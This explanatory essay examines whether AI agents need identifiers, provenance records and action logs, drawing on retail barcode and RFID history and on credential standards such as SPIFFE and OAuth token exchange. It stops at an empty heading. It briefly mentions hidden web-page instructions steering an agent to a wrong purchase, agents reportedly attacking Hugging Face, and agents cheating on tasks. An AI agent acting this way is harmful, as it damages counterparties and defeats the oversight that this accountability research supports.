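# Traceability for AI agents: whether identifiers, provenance records and action logs are needed for wide deployment

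## What does tracing an AI agent mean, and what is claimed for it?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions through tools or other services, with limited human direction. Agents buy goods, change software, send email and hand parts of their work to other agents. Traceability is the ability to identify which agent took an action, what authority it had, and who is responsible. Some people argue that agents can be widely deployed only if their actions are traceable, and compare this to the product tracking that helped retail chains grow. Others expect traceability to bring mainly paperwork, surveillance or a barrier to small firms.

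The limited human supervision that makes agents attractive also makes them hard to trace, because fewer people see what happened. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes agents as a way for firms to scale up decisions with limited human supervision. When a clerk orders the wrong part, a manager can ask the clerk about it. A manager can ask an agent too, but the reply is new model output, which is a poor substitute for a record made at the time.

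### The parties

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments. Agents differ from chatbots and traditional software in two ways that matter for tracing. First, a chatbot deals only with its user, but an agent deals directly with the world, for instance with a flight-booking site, so it can harm people who never chose to use it. Second, an agent can adapt to instructions that leave a lot open, rather than following its code as traditional software does, so knowing the instruction is not enough to know what the agent did.

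The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The deployer is whoever puts the agent into use. A counterparty is an outside website, merchant, service or other agent that deals with the agent. Someone who runs an agent on a laptop for private errands is both principal and deployer. In a company, several parties share these roles. An employee sets the task, a manager reviews the result, and the corporation employs them both. Chan and colleagues think each could bear some of the responsibility.

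Thousands of users may be running the same model at the same moment, so Chan and colleagues use the term "agent instance" for one running copy serving one user, with its own history, memory and tools. Two instances of the same model can have different users and behave differently, so knowing which model was involved in an accident isn't enough to identify the instance.

### Identity, authority and action

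Tracing identity means finding out who acted. An agent identifier is a label that distinguishes one agent, or one running copy of it, from others. A credential is data that lets the agent prove its identity or its permission to act. A label alone is not enough to trace who acted. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) describes a software pipeline that approved a release based on fourteen evidence records, all with empty identity fields. The one identifier that remained named a runtime slot shared by two different releases, so it could not be used to distinguish them.

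An AI agent is not a legal person, so the trace has to end at a human or a company. Chan and colleagues call this link identity binding, in which someone authenticates a legal identity and attaches it to the agent or its actions. An intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only to authorised parties for purposes such as legal action.

Authority concerns who allowed the action. It passes along a delegation chain, from a principal to an agent and on to further agents, and can change along the way. A NIST security control for computer systems in general, *SA-8(22) Accountability And Traceability*, similarly calls for tracing security-relevant actions to the entity on whose behalf the system takes them, and for recording the details in a trustworthy way.

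An action log is the basic record of what an agent did, listing events such as tool calls and their results in time order. A provenance record shows where an input, output or component came from and what changed it. These records form an audit trail if they are linked well enough for an outsider to reconstruct and check a course of action.

A system can easily have some parts of traceability and lack others. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) points out that a traditional log typically records an action, such as "payment executed", without linking it to what the user wanted, who approved it or how the task was delegated.

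### The wrong ticket

Kühlewind and Birkholz's text is an individual draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body that has not adopted it. It gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that they cannot cancel.

Suppose a different firm runs each of the three agents. Nobody need have hacked anything. The user has a ticket and a card statement, wants a refund, and without further records cannot answer any of the following:

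1. What did the user's own agent pass on? The word "cheap" may have dropped out at the very first step.
2. What did the agency's agent request from the airline, and which fares came back? Perhaps the airline offered no economy seat, or perhaps it did and the agency's agent ranked it low.
3. Did anyone authorise a purchase at that price, on those terms? A spending limit may have existed and got lost between two firms.
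4. Which company stands behind each agent? The user picked one of them and may not know that the others took part.
5. Are the answers reliable? Each firm keeps its own log, and each has a reason to blame the other two.

The first two questions are about action, the third is about authority, and the fourth is about identity. The last is about evidence, and it arises even if all three firms log everything. The user needs the original request, the handovers and the purchase to be linked across companies that may have no common record system.

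Even complete records might not be enough to recover the money. Suppose the logs show that the user's agent asked for "good value", that the agency's agent ranked fares by comfort per euro, and that the airline's agent sold exactly what the agency's agent requested. Everyone could then see what happened, but who bears the loss would still depend on contracts and law.

### Being able to trace, being open, having to answer

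Transparency means that outsiders can get information about a system. A firm can publish a lot about its agents and still leave a user unable to reconstruct a purchase an agent made. If a firm keeps sealed logs that only a court may open, its agents are traceable but not very transparent.

*Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) examines how AI principles and policy documents from around the world use the term "traceability". Kroll derives a set of software requirements from these documents, matches them to existing tools and procedures, and identifies the gaps. In Kroll's account, traceability covers how a system worked, and how and why people created it, in a way that explains its behavior. Kroll considers transparency useful when it connects the record of how a system worked to the human decisions behind it and to the goals of governance.

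That standard is demanding because, for the wrong ticket, it would cover why the agency's agent ranks fares as it does and who chose that ranking, well beyond the path of a single request. Engineering standards can require much less. Azarang quotes a definition from the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 that covers only the degree to which a relationship can be established between two or more "logical entities", such as a requirement and a test. Azarang also distinguishes traceability from provenance (where a thing came from) and justifiability (whether the evidence available at the time warranted the step). Of the three, only a check of justifiability can find that a step should not have been taken. The paper is about software releases, but the distinction also applies to the ticket, since a purchase can be fully traceable even if no one should have approved it.

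Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain an action and can be made to bear consequences, though not all scholars include the consequences. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) reviews definitions across fields. It describes a proposal by Weitzner and colleagues to make data leaks easy to trace and leave punishment to the legal system, and another by Küsters and colleagues that formally defines accountability in relation to verifiability.

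*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability, the goal, means that an auditor can work out whether the system kept to its policy and, if not, who is responsible. Auditability means that the system produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is reconstructing what happened from that evidence. In the paper's example, a company agent reads customer records and emails someone information it should not have disclosed, which raises the questions of what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. The paper concludes from this that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability".

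Their definitions make the conclusion close to a tautology, because they define accountability as something an auditor achieves from the record. The conclusion looks less secure if accountability also includes consequences. A rule that made the deployer refund every wrong ticket, whatever the cause, would make someone answer without any action log from inside the agents. The user would need proof of the order and the name of the deployer, but no record of which agent misread what. Even with a perfect audit trail, nobody has to answer for an error unless a court, contract or regulator can make them. *Decision Provenance* (2018), which studies data flows across connected systems under different owners, makes the more modest claim that provenance exposes relations and dependencies that might otherwise stay hidden, but will not solve every accountability problem.

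### Precondition, help or burden

People who call traceability important for agents can mean quite different things, and different evidence would bear them out.

The strongest claim is that wide deployment is impossible without traceability. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, when they write that the benefits of broad adoption "cannot be realized" without an understanding of how identification, authentication and authorisation apply to agents. Their claim is about benefits and understanding, so it stops short of saying that firms cannot deploy agents without logs. Supporting the strongest claim would require evidence of deployments that stalled for lack of identifiers or records and went ahead once these were in place. A single clear case of agents spreading widely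 without them would refute it.

A more modest claim is that traceability helps by making deployment cheaper or safer. Useful evidence for this would compare similar deployments with and without tracing and show a difference in fraud losses, investigation time, insurance premiums, or the number of merchants that accept agents. The savings must exceed the cost of keeping the records. The comparison must also account for the likelihood that careful firms keep better logs and would have fewer accidents even without them.

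Sceptics see traceability as a compliance cost with little return. They would be right if firms kept records only when a law or customer required it, hardly anyone read them, harm continued at the same rate, no one was held responsible for it, and the expense drove small firms out of the market. In response to the objection that auditing is too costly or invasive, Nian and colleagues argue that developers should design better evidence by recording selectively, redacting and encrypting. Their reply is fair on cost, where they have a working prototype, but they concede that they have not established which privacy measures leave a record good enough for an audit.

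A log can help one party and burden another. In the ticket example, the user benefits from the airline's log, but the airline pays to keep it.

The precondition claim also depends heavily on how much tracing counts as traceability. Chan and colleagues observe that when an agent works through a service that already authenticates its user, such as a bank, its actions are by default attributable to that user. If a login is enough, a large share of agent use is already traceable, and the claim is true but uninformative. If traceability requires Kroll's full account, very little use may qualify, and any wide deployment of agents counts against the claim. The reading worth testing is that a counterparty or a harmed person must be able to trace an action to someone who has to answer for it, which requires more than a login but less than Kroll's full account.

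### The case for shared infrastructure

Chan and colleagues make the broadest argument for building such systems. Much research on agents focuses on changing the agent itself, through training, prompting or protection against attack. They consider this useful but insufficient, partly because robustness against attackers is so hard to achieve that companies may want other assurances before they hand over valuable work. They compare the problem to road safety, where driver training helps but roads also need traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. For agents, they propose "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents interact with others.

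It would have three functions. Attribution ties actions and other information to agents, users or other actors, through identity binding, certificates about an agent's properties, and agent IDs. Interaction covers how agents deal with the world, including separate channels for agent traffic, layers where a person can reject an action, protocols for communication between agents, and mechanisms for enforcing commitments. Response means detecting and repairing harm, through incident reports and rollbacks that undo what an agent did.

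In the wrong-ticket example, attribution would show the user which firms were involved. An oversight layer would have paused the purchase and asked for approval, and a rollback would cancel the ticket. So oversight and rollbacks could spare the user the loss without anyone working out who was at fault. They are also easier to start with because, as Chan and colleagues note, they are useful even if few actors adopt them, while an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. But merchants may resist sales that customers can roll back, and users who can reverse everything have less reason to watch their agents.

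The paper's abstract calls agent infrastructure "indispensable", and its introduction says it will "likely be crucial". For tracing in particular, the paper claims only that tying an agent's actions to a user, or identity binding, could support accountability and so lower the barriers to adoption, not that adoption requires it. Its evidence is an analogy with HTTPS, the protocol for secure web connections, which made possible an online retail market worth trillions of dollars. The analogy is weaker than it looks because HTTPS normally lets shoppers check a shop's web address without identifying themselves, whereas identity binding would ask the shopper's side to identify itself. The paper's other comparison, with identity checks on ride-hailing drivers, is closer to the case.

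Chan and colleagues describe how such systems can fail. The company TRUSTe certified the privacy practices of websites but often did not check them, and one study the paper cites found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Bad infrastructure can also become hard to replace. The protocol that routes traffic between internet networks lets any participant announce a route without proof, and in 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan took it down worldwide. Networks have still been slow to adopt a verifiable version. Chan and colleagues add that identity binding does not settle who is liable for what an agent does.

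A more urgent call came in August 2026, after a workshop of twenty-five people from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) argue that people harmed by an untraceable agent have no recourse. They propose that agents register with a third party that can connect each one to a legally responsible person, who could use a pseudonym if necessary. Higher-stakes activities would require more identification, just as people show ID to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They think industry could begin without a new law, using existing and proposed standards. They also want AI companies to publish "model deployment cards", which are regular reports on how models behave in use. These cards would add transparency more than traceability, as defined above. They might disclose how often a company's agents cheat on tasks, but they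 would not help anyone find the agent that bought the ticket.

The examples Hadfield and colleagues give are better evidence that traceability helps than that wide deployment requires it. They open with a report from Cloudflare, an internet company, that requests from AI agents had risen by more than 1,700%, and add that the infrastructure to identify and track agents is still lacking. They also cite a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators eventually traced those agents to OpenAI. Hadfield and colleagues worry more about harder cases in the future, such as an attacker who hides the evidence or an AI that acts on no human's behalf. Neither would have much reason to register, so a registry would constrain them only where the parties they deal with refuse unregistered agents.

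## What did product tracking do for retail?

Retailers have tried two kinds of product tracking, barcodes and radio tags. Barcodes arrived in American supermarkets in 1974 and spread to nearly everything that shops sell. Radio tags, which Walmart demanded from its suppliers in 2003, faltered within a few years but caught on later in another form. Studies of both show roughly what the tracking earned, who paid for it, and how much of the growth of retail chains it can explain.

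### How the barcode works

The original barcode system, the Universal Product Code, gave each product a ten-digit number. A central body sold the manufacturer the first five digits, which identified the company. The manufacturer chose the other five, using a different number for each size or flavour, and printed the whole number on the package as a pattern of bars. At the checkout, a scanner read the bars and the store's computer looked up the price. Registration was cheap. *Upstream, Downstream* (Basker and Simcoe, 2020) puts the one-time fee at between a couple of hundred dollars and a little over $10,000, depending on the firm's revenue, and one registration covered up to 100,000 products.

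The number in an ordinary barcode identifies a type of product, so every nine-ounce bag of the same potato chips carries the same number. A shop therefore cannot use it to pick out the bags from a recalled batch, as Melanie Nuce-Hilton of GS1 US, the organisation that now runs the system in America, explains in MIT CTL's logistics podcast *Innovation in Motion* (2024). The equivalent for AI agents would be a label that identifies the model but not which running copy acted.

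Grocers adopted the barcode to speed up the checkout. In the early 1970s they made less than a penny of after-tax profit on each dollar of sales, cashiers keyed in prices by hand, and staff put a sticker on every item. *Reading Between the Lines* (Gerena, 2014) recounts that the consulting firm McKinsey based its case for the barcode on quickly measurable savings in checkout labour and pricing. McKinsey also expected better inventory management, but played it down because retailers cared more about immediate profit. Large general stores began using scanners to manage stock only in the 1980s.

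The designers expected retailers to get most of the benefit, while manufacturers would have to redesign their labels. According to Basker and Simcoe, manufacturers joined partly because they feared that each large chain would otherwise impose its own code.

### What the scanners earned

Basker (2012), in *Raising the Barcode Scanner*, measured how scanners affected the stores that bought them. A trade association had listed scanner installations by store and month from 1974 to 1984. Basker was able to match 3,683 of these installations, about 35% of the total, with certainty to US census records on individual stores for 1972, 1977 and 1982.

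Comparing stores with and without scanners would have been misleading, because the early buyers were already larger, more productive and faster growing. Basker therefore kept only stores that had installed a scanner by the end of 1984, and compared those that already had one with those still to get one. The equation is:

ln(productivityᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β × Scannerᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Productivity is the revenue of store *i* in year *t* per dollar of payroll. The term αᵢ accounts for permanent differences between stores, and δₜ accounts for changes that affected all stores in that year. Scannerᵢₜ is the fraction of the year that the store had a scanner, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. Basker estimates that β, the effect of the scanner, is a productivity gain of about 4.5%.

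That is a causal effect only if the timing of installation was unrelated to other changes at the store. Basker checked whether stores that were about to install a scanner were already doing unusually well the year before, and found no sign that they were. This is reassuring, but some stores may still have got a better manager and a scanner in the same year.

The gain came from payroll, which fell by 5.3%, while revenue did not measurably change. The average store in the sample saved about $36,500 a year in 1982 dollars. Stores gained only about 2.2% in the year of installation, and later gains depended heavily on what they sold. A store gained 1.4% if half its revenue came from packaged groceries, the first goods to carry barcodes, and 5.7% if 70% did.

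The early scanners probably did not pay for themselves. Basker estimates that a scanning system for one of the larger stores that bought early cost about $300,000 in the same dollars. At $36,500 a year, the store would have needed more than eight years to recover that cost, even without maintenance or interest, and some stores upgraded their scanners within a few years.

Adoption was slow at first. By mid-1976, 4,412 manufacturers had registered for a code, but retailers had installed only 78 scanners. Basker concludes that weak short-run profit was a bigger obstacle than a failure to coordinate, with each side waiting for the other. If coordination had been the main obstacle, Basker argues, profits should have risen quickly once stores and manufacturers adopted the system, but costs stayed high relative to savings.

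The two explanations overlap more than this suggests, because a scanner saved little money in a store where few goods had barcodes. But a rough calculation supports Basker's explanation. Even a store that gained 5.7% would have saved only about $46,000 a year, so it would have needed more than six years to recover its investment.

The first stores to buy scanners relied on forecasts from McKinsey and the equipment makers, and few had measured their own productivity beforehand. In one set of interviews that Basker cites, 23 of 50 early adopters reported faster checkouts, 12 reported no improvement or a decline, and 15 had no clear result. Politics reduced the savings further. Unions feared job losses and consumer groups feared mispricing, and by 1976 six states required stores with scanners to keep putting a price on each item. Even so, more than 10,000 supermarkets had scanners by the end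 of 1984. By then the machines could read damaged or wet barcodes, and most groceries had barcodes.

### Suppliers and the growth of chains

Barcodes and scanners are useless without each other. The industry's planners thought the system needed barcodes on three-quarters of grocery products and scanners in 8,000 supermarkets to become worthwhile. Senior executives from grocery manufacturers and retailers had designed the code together and could push their own companies to adopt it. They were also lucky, Gerena notes, because new federal rules in 1973 forced many food makers to redesign their labels anyway.

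Outside groceries, large retailers forced suppliers to adopt barcodes. Kmart required its clothing suppliers to put a barcode on every item from 1983, and Walmart followed in 1987. But Supply Chain Digest's *What Actually Happened* (2007) reports that thousands of Kmart's vendors had still not complied years after its mandates.

Basker and Simcoe linked manufacturers' product code registrations between 1975 and 1992 with census records on about 779,300 manufacturing firms, and compared each firm that registered with one of similar size and past growth that never did. Employment at the registering firms rose by about 10% relative to the comparison firms in the year of registration. In the final version of the research, it rose by another 10% over the next two years, whereas an earlier version, which Basker and Simcoe summarised in a 2017 column, had it levelling off after the year of registration.

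Basker and Simcoe think it equally likely that demand led manufacturers to register for barcodes as the reverse, since a manufacturer that had just won a large order from Walmart would register because Walmart required it. Total manufacturing employment barely changed over the period, so adopters probably took business from firms outside the system rather than creating jobs overall. The barcode mostly gave suppliers access to large customers, and Basker and Simcoe found no gain in manufacturers' productivity.

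The link between product tracking and retail chains is partly theoretical. Holmes's *Bar Codes Lead to Frequent Deliveries and Superstores* (1999) models how a retailer should organise its stores when computers can track stock. In the model, tracking and frequent deliveries make each other more valuable, and stores that adopt tracking tend to grow. Frequent deliveries are more useful to a retailer that knows each day what it has sold than to one that counts its shelves once a month. They also suit large stores, which sell enough to fill the trucks. The model fits what happened to American retail, but it does not measure how much of the growth came from barcodes.

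Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of product tracking on retail. Basker calls the evidence linking scanners to the wider choice of products in supermarkets circumstantial. Earlier research by Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, which Basker discusses, found that almost all productivity growth in American retail in the 1990s came from stores opening and closing, particularly new chain stores replacing independent ones. But their data could not separate the effect of technology from that of good management or size. The process also seems to have been slow, since Basker and Simcoe's column places most of the growth of large chains in the 1990s and early 2000s, after retailers and suppliers had spent decades investing in computers, electronic ordering and new ways of working.

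Retail chains did not need the barcode to become large, because chains that were already large helped to create it. Kroger and A&P, two of the biggest supermarket companies in the country, had executives on the committee that designed the code, years before the first scan. Retail history supports the claim that tracking helped chains grow further, but not the stronger claim that they could not have grown without it.

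### Walmart's radio tags

A radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag is a small chip with an antenna. A reader's radio waves power the chip, which sends back its identification number. The reader works without a line of sight to the tag and can read hundreds of tags in a second, so workers don't have to find and scan each label. In June 2003 Walmart told its 100 largest suppliers to put tags on the cases and pallets they shipped to the company, and said it wanted every supplier to do so by 2006.

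Each tag had its own serial number, so Walmart could follow a single case. *Does RFID Reduce Out of Stocks?* (Hardgrave, Waller and Miller, 2005) lists eight reads of one case within a week, from the door of a distribution centre to a store's back room, the sales floor and finally the machine that crushes empty boxes.

Walmart commissioned the three researchers to find out whether these records helped keep its shelves full. They picked 12 stores at random from the 104 that had RFID readers, and 12 similar stores without readers as controls. For 29 weeks in 2005, an outside crew walked through the stores every day and recorded empty shelf space. Neither the crew nor the store staff knew which products had tagged cases.

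For the first eight weeks the test stores worked as usual. Then Walmart began to combine tag reads with sales data to produce a daily list of goods for staff to bring out from the back room, which staff had previously compiled by looking at shelves or scanning boxes. Walmart at first capped the list at ten items per department per day, and later removed the cap. Hardgrave and colleagues counted empty spaces for 4,554 products:

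| Average weekly out-of-stocks | No automatic list | Capped list | Full list | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test stores | 474 | 399 | 352 | −26% |
| Control stores | 408 | 406 | 387 | −5% |

The control stores improved too, by 5%, perhaps because of Walmart's other efforts or because the staff knew someone was checking. Subtracting this from the 26% leaves about 21% as the effect of RFID.

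Walmart first announced that RFID had reduced out-of-stocks by 16%, a figure that RFID Journal's *Report Shows How Wal-Mart Did It* (2005) repeated. The better estimate is 21%, which comes from the same experiment and appears in the published paper, *Measuring the Impact of RFID on Out of Stocks at Wal-Mart* (Hardgrave, Langford and colleagues, 2008). A university press release, *Research Suggests RFID Is Making A Difference* (2005), reports a 26% fall and adds that test stores outperformed control stores by 63%. Since 63% of 26% is about 16%, Walmart's figure was probably the product of the two. Critics objected to weighting the result this way, and in 2007 Hardgrave and colleagues revised the paper to show the control stores' figures for the same periods. They also dropped control stores that no longer had a matching test store, since including them had exaggerated the control group's improvement.

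The full comparison in the Walmart study covers seven test stores and their matched controls, fewer than the study's design suggests. Five other test stores stopped receiving tagged goods when Walmart reorganised its distribution centres, and their replacements joined too late to be included. Walmart also paid for the study, and Simon Langford, who ran its RFID programme, co-wrote the published version. However, out-of-stocks in the test stores fell much faster for tagged products than for similar untagged ones, which is hard to explain by better staff or extra attention.

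### Why the first programme faltered

Although tags kept shelves fuller, they didn't spread, mainly because suppliers paid for them and Walmart got most of the benefit. Suppliers had to buy the tags, attach them and install equipment, and one observer in Computerworld's *Some suppliers gain from failed Wal-Mart RFID edict* described some as "hemorrhaging money" to comply. The consultancy Forrester expected most suppliers to attach tags in their distribution centres, just before shipping, because tagging during manufacture could cost a company more than $100 million. Tags attached that late gave suppliers no new information about their own factories.

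Walmart tried to make tagging useful to suppliers by posting its tag reads on a website, where suppliers could confirm deliveries or dispute Walmart's claims that goods were missing (Packaging World, *Wal-Mart's RFID program*). But a supplier sold more only if a store acted on the information. In February 2009 Procter & Gamble stopped tagging promotional displays for Walmart. According to *Perspectives on Wal-Mart's RFID Timeline* (Gilmore, 2009), the implied reason was that Walmart could not use the data to get the displays onto the sales floor.

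Baseline's *Wal-Mart’s Faltering RFID Initiative* reports that by 2007 only about 600 of Walmart's roughly 60,000 suppliers had taken part in its RFID programme, and that Walmart had equipped five distribution centres instead of the planned twelve. Enforcement was also weak. In 2008 Walmart announced penalties of two to three dollars for each untagged pallet sent to its Sam's Club warehouse stores, then cut them to 12 cents in January 2009.

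Walmart had also started in the wrong place, the supply chain. Hardgrave told O'Connor (2014), in *Can RFID save brick-and-mortar retailers after all?*, that looking back, this "almost seems silly". Many warehouses already made very few errors, so there was little to improve, whereas stores were chaotic.

Department stores had more success by tagging individual items. Macy's began a trial in 2009, with tags inside the price labels on clothes. An employee could walk around a rack with a reader and learn which sizes were missing. Macy's could count its stock once or twice a year with barcodes and up to 24 times a year with tags, and the more frequent counts kept its records more than 90% accurate. Accuracy mattered more by then, because customers had begun to check online whether a store had an item. Nuce-Hilton says that most department stores' records were only about 65% accurate, which is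 too low to reliably tell online customers whether a store has a particular dress in their size.

Walmart returned to RFID in 2020 by requiring tags on individual clothing items, and extended the requirement to more categories in 2022. Suppliers still pay for the tags, but Arkansas Online cites a McKinsey estimate that tag prices had fallen by about 80% in ten years. Other large retailers wanted the tags too, so a supplier could spread the cost over several customers. Tags may still be too expensive for low-margin groceries, where barcodes are still the norm.

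### When tracking pays

Four conditions help to explain these different outcomes.

Whoever pays for the tracking needs to benefit from it. Supermarkets bought the scanners and saved on payroll, although the early savings were too small. Suppliers paid for Walmart's first tags, while the gains came in Walmart's stores. The benefit can simply be keeping a customer, as it was for clothing makers that printed barcodes because Kmart told them to. But this works only if the customer is serious about the requirement, and Walmart's 12-cent penalty suggests that it was not.

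Manufacturers and retailers also both have to take part. Barcodes needed scanners, and tags were of little use while many of Walmart's own stores had no readers. Basker and Simcoe found that a manufacturer was about twice as likely to register for barcodes in a given year when adoption was one standard deviation higher among other firms selling through the same kinds of shop.

The identifier has to be cheap and shared across retailers. With one registration, a manufacturer could label all its products for every chain. If each chain had used its own codes, the manufacturer would have needed separate packaging and stock for each one. High prices were a large part of the problem with the first RFID tags, and cheaper tags made it practical to label individual garments.

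Finally, firms have to invest in using the records. Walmart's shelves filled up because staff acted on a list generated from tag reads. Supermarkets needed new software, electronic ordering and different delivery schedules before their scanners were much use beyond the checkout.

These conditions come from a handful of cases that differ in several ways, so the cases can't show that each condition is necessary. Thousands of supermarkets, for example, bought scanners before the investment had clearly paid off. The cases do suggest where AI agents might run into trouble. A deployer would pay to identify an agent and log its actions, while much of the benefit would go to merchants and to people the agent might harm. Walmart's first RFID programme had a similar problem. Merchants could give deployers more reason to pay by refusing agents they can't identify, as Kmart did with unmarked clothes.

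### Where the comparison breaks down

In one respect, agents should be easier to track than groceries, because an agent's identifier is data. It needs no printed label, and a website can check it without buying a laser scanner. The first half of a barcode identifies a company, which advocates also want agent identifiers to do. But stores adopted barcodes to save labour, and the savings did not depend on holding anyone responsible for harm. Laws that require firms to trace contaminated food have a purpose much closer to accountability.

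Products are also easier to count than software agents because they can't be copied. If forty cases of soup came into a store and thirty-one went out, nine should be in the back room, and an employee can go and count them. An agent can be duplicated in moments, and the copy may carry the original's credentials.

A case of soup also has little worth tracking besides its location, which Walmart learned from eight reads. An agent chooses what to do, and a list of the places it visited leaves out those choices, which are the most important part. For the business-class ticket, such a list would name the three agents but not show which of them dropped the word "cheap".

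Product records and agent logs also differ in who writes them. Walmart's readers recorded the movements of each case, and the tag supplied only a number. Mistakes still happened, for instance when someone scanned the same barcode twice, but people made them, not the products. An agent's log often comes from the agent's own software, on a system run by the company that might have to pay for the agent's errors. A store that doubts its inventory records can count its stock again. An agent's past actions can't be observed again, so anyone who doubts its log has to rely on another party having kept a record.

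## How can an agent be identified and tied to someone responsible?

The easiest way to get an agent into an email account or a booking site is to give it the owner's password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes this as common for both personal and work accounts. The site then can't tell the agent from the owner, which makes it hard to trace who did what.

### Borrowed passwords

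If an employee gives an agent their password to the company's file store, the server opens a session under the employee's account and logs every request in that session under the account name. The server receives no information about the agent, so it cannot record that an agent made the requests. The same happens if the employee hands over a session cookie or a token, a string of characters that software presents in place of a password.

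The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, gives two examples reported by members in its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026). At private equity firms, AI assistants investigating possible acquisitions signed in to email and SharePoint as partners of the firm. At insurance companies, agents decided claims while signed in as human adjusters. In both cases the logs attributed the agents' work to the humans. The Foundation names no firms and gives no numbers, so the examples show that this happens in heavily regulated businesses, but not how often. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures suggesting that it is the norm: only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed passwords for software.

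A shared login can still be traced to the account holder, so the log would be enough to establish who is liable if account holders had to answer for everything done under their names. But this rule would be hard on an adjuster whose employer installed the agent. An adjuster who approved a fraudulent claim could also blame the agent, and the insurer could not disprove this from the log. The OpenID Foundation concludes that investigators cannot determine whether the person or the agent was responsible. This is slightly too strong, since network addresses, timing or the agent's own records might show who acted, but the insurer would have to look well beyond its ordinary log.

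Sharing credentials also makes it hard to stop the agent. If the insurer changes the adjuster's password to block the agent, the adjuster is locked out too. Plain API keys and tokens work for anyone who holds them, and NIST notes that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

### A credential of its own

The OpenID Foundation's most important recommendation is to give agents distinct identities, with credentials linked to both the agent software and the person or organisation it works for. The simplest way to do this is to give each agent a separate account. The insurer creates "claims-agent-3", records which department owns it, and can then see in its log which decisions the agent made. It can also close that account without affecting any adjuster.

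A separate account with a permanent password is still easy to steal. Certificates reduce this risk. The agent's software generates two matching keys, a private one that it keeps and a public one that it can share. An authority signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to claims-agent-3. When the agent connects to a server, it signs some fresh data with the private key, and the server checks the signature against the certificate. The private key never leaves the agent's machine, so someone who intercepts the exchange can't reuse it to impersonate the agent.

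Large companies already do this for ordinary software with SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a standard for naming and authenticating workloads, meaning running programs. SPIRE, the software that commonly implements it, issues a credential in this way:

1. The operator registers a rule, for instance that a program started from a particular software package on the company's servers is the booking agent.
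2. When the program starts, it asks a SPIRE component on the same machine for an identity. It needs no password to do so.
3. The component asks the operating system what the program is and where it came from, and compares the answer with the rule.
4. If they match, SPIRE issues a signed credential with the program's name, which typically expires within hours or less.
5. SPIRE keeps renewing the credential while the program runs. After the program stops, the last credential soon expires.

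With SPIFFE, no one has to store a permanent secret in a file, and a stolen credential soon becomes useless. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), a newer effort at the Internet Engineering Task Force, builds on SPIFFE for programs that call each other across different systems. Otsuka and colleagues rate the two together as production-ready. That rating fits SPIFFE better than WIMSE, which NIST still lists among emerging standards.

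A drawback of using SPIFFE for agents is that a program can misbehave even when its identity is genuine. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". A web page with hidden instructions could cause the booking agent to buy the wrong ticket, and the agent's credential would still be valid. Credentials are still worth using, just as employee badges are, even though employees can also be tricked. A counterparty can use a credential to check whom it is dealing with, but not whether to expect good behaviour.

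### The flight, with tokens

A workload credential doesn't identify the user an agent is acting for, but OAuth can. OAuth is the standard behind the screens where you allow an app to see your calendar, and its Token Exchange extension has separate fields for the user and the agent.

Take the user from the wrong-ticket example, and suppose at first that the user, the booking agency and the airline all rely on one login service. The user signs in there and permits an assistant to book flights. The assistant then sends the login service two things, a token that represents the user and a credential of its own, and asks for a new token to use at the booking agency. The login service checks both, decides whether this assistant may act for this user, and signs a token with the following contents:

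| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | travel-login | The login service that issued the token |
| sub | user-4821 | The user, or "subject" |
| act | {"sub": "assistant-77"} | The agent now acting for the user, or "actor" |
| aud | booking-agency | The only recipient that should accept the token |
| scope | book-flight | What the token permits |
| exp | ten minutes from now | When the token expires |

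The agency can verify the login service's signature and record that assistant-77 made a booking for user-4821. If the login service had left out the "act" field, the agency would see only the user, as it would with a shared password. The standard calls the first case delegation and the second impersonation.

Now the agency's own agent has to buy the ticket from the airline. It sends the login service the token it received, together with its own credential, and asks for a token to use at the airline. The new token still names the user as the subject, but it has one actor nested inside another:

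```
"sub": "user-4821",
"act": {
    "sub": "agency-agent-5",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant-77" }
}
```

The outer actor is the agent contacting the airline, and the inner actor is the agent that came before it. Each further agent would add another layer.

The airline can verify that the login service issued this token, that no one has altered it, that it is meant for the airline and that it has not expired. An add-on called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) ties the token to a private key, so the airline can also check that the sender holds that key and did not steal the token.

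The airline can verify little about the earlier steps. Only the login service can match user-4821 to a person. The airline also has to rely on the login service's statement that assistant-77 took part, because it has no signature from the assistant itself. Under the standard, earlier actors are listed for information only, and a recipient must not consider them when deciding whether to grant access. The token doesn't record what the agents told each other, so the user needs records of the conversation to find where the word "cheap" was dropped.

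The example also assumes that three firms trust one login service, which is the hardest part. In practice, the agency might use its own account with the airline. The OpenID Foundation warns that at the end of a long chain, the final service may see only the last agent, not the human or the agents in between. It says that existing token formats do not cleanly represent such a chain, and Otsuka and colleagues say that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but lacks chaining. Nested actors partly address both problems by providing a way to record the chain, but Otsuka and colleagues say that there is no deployed standard for verifying one.

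### Passing on less authority

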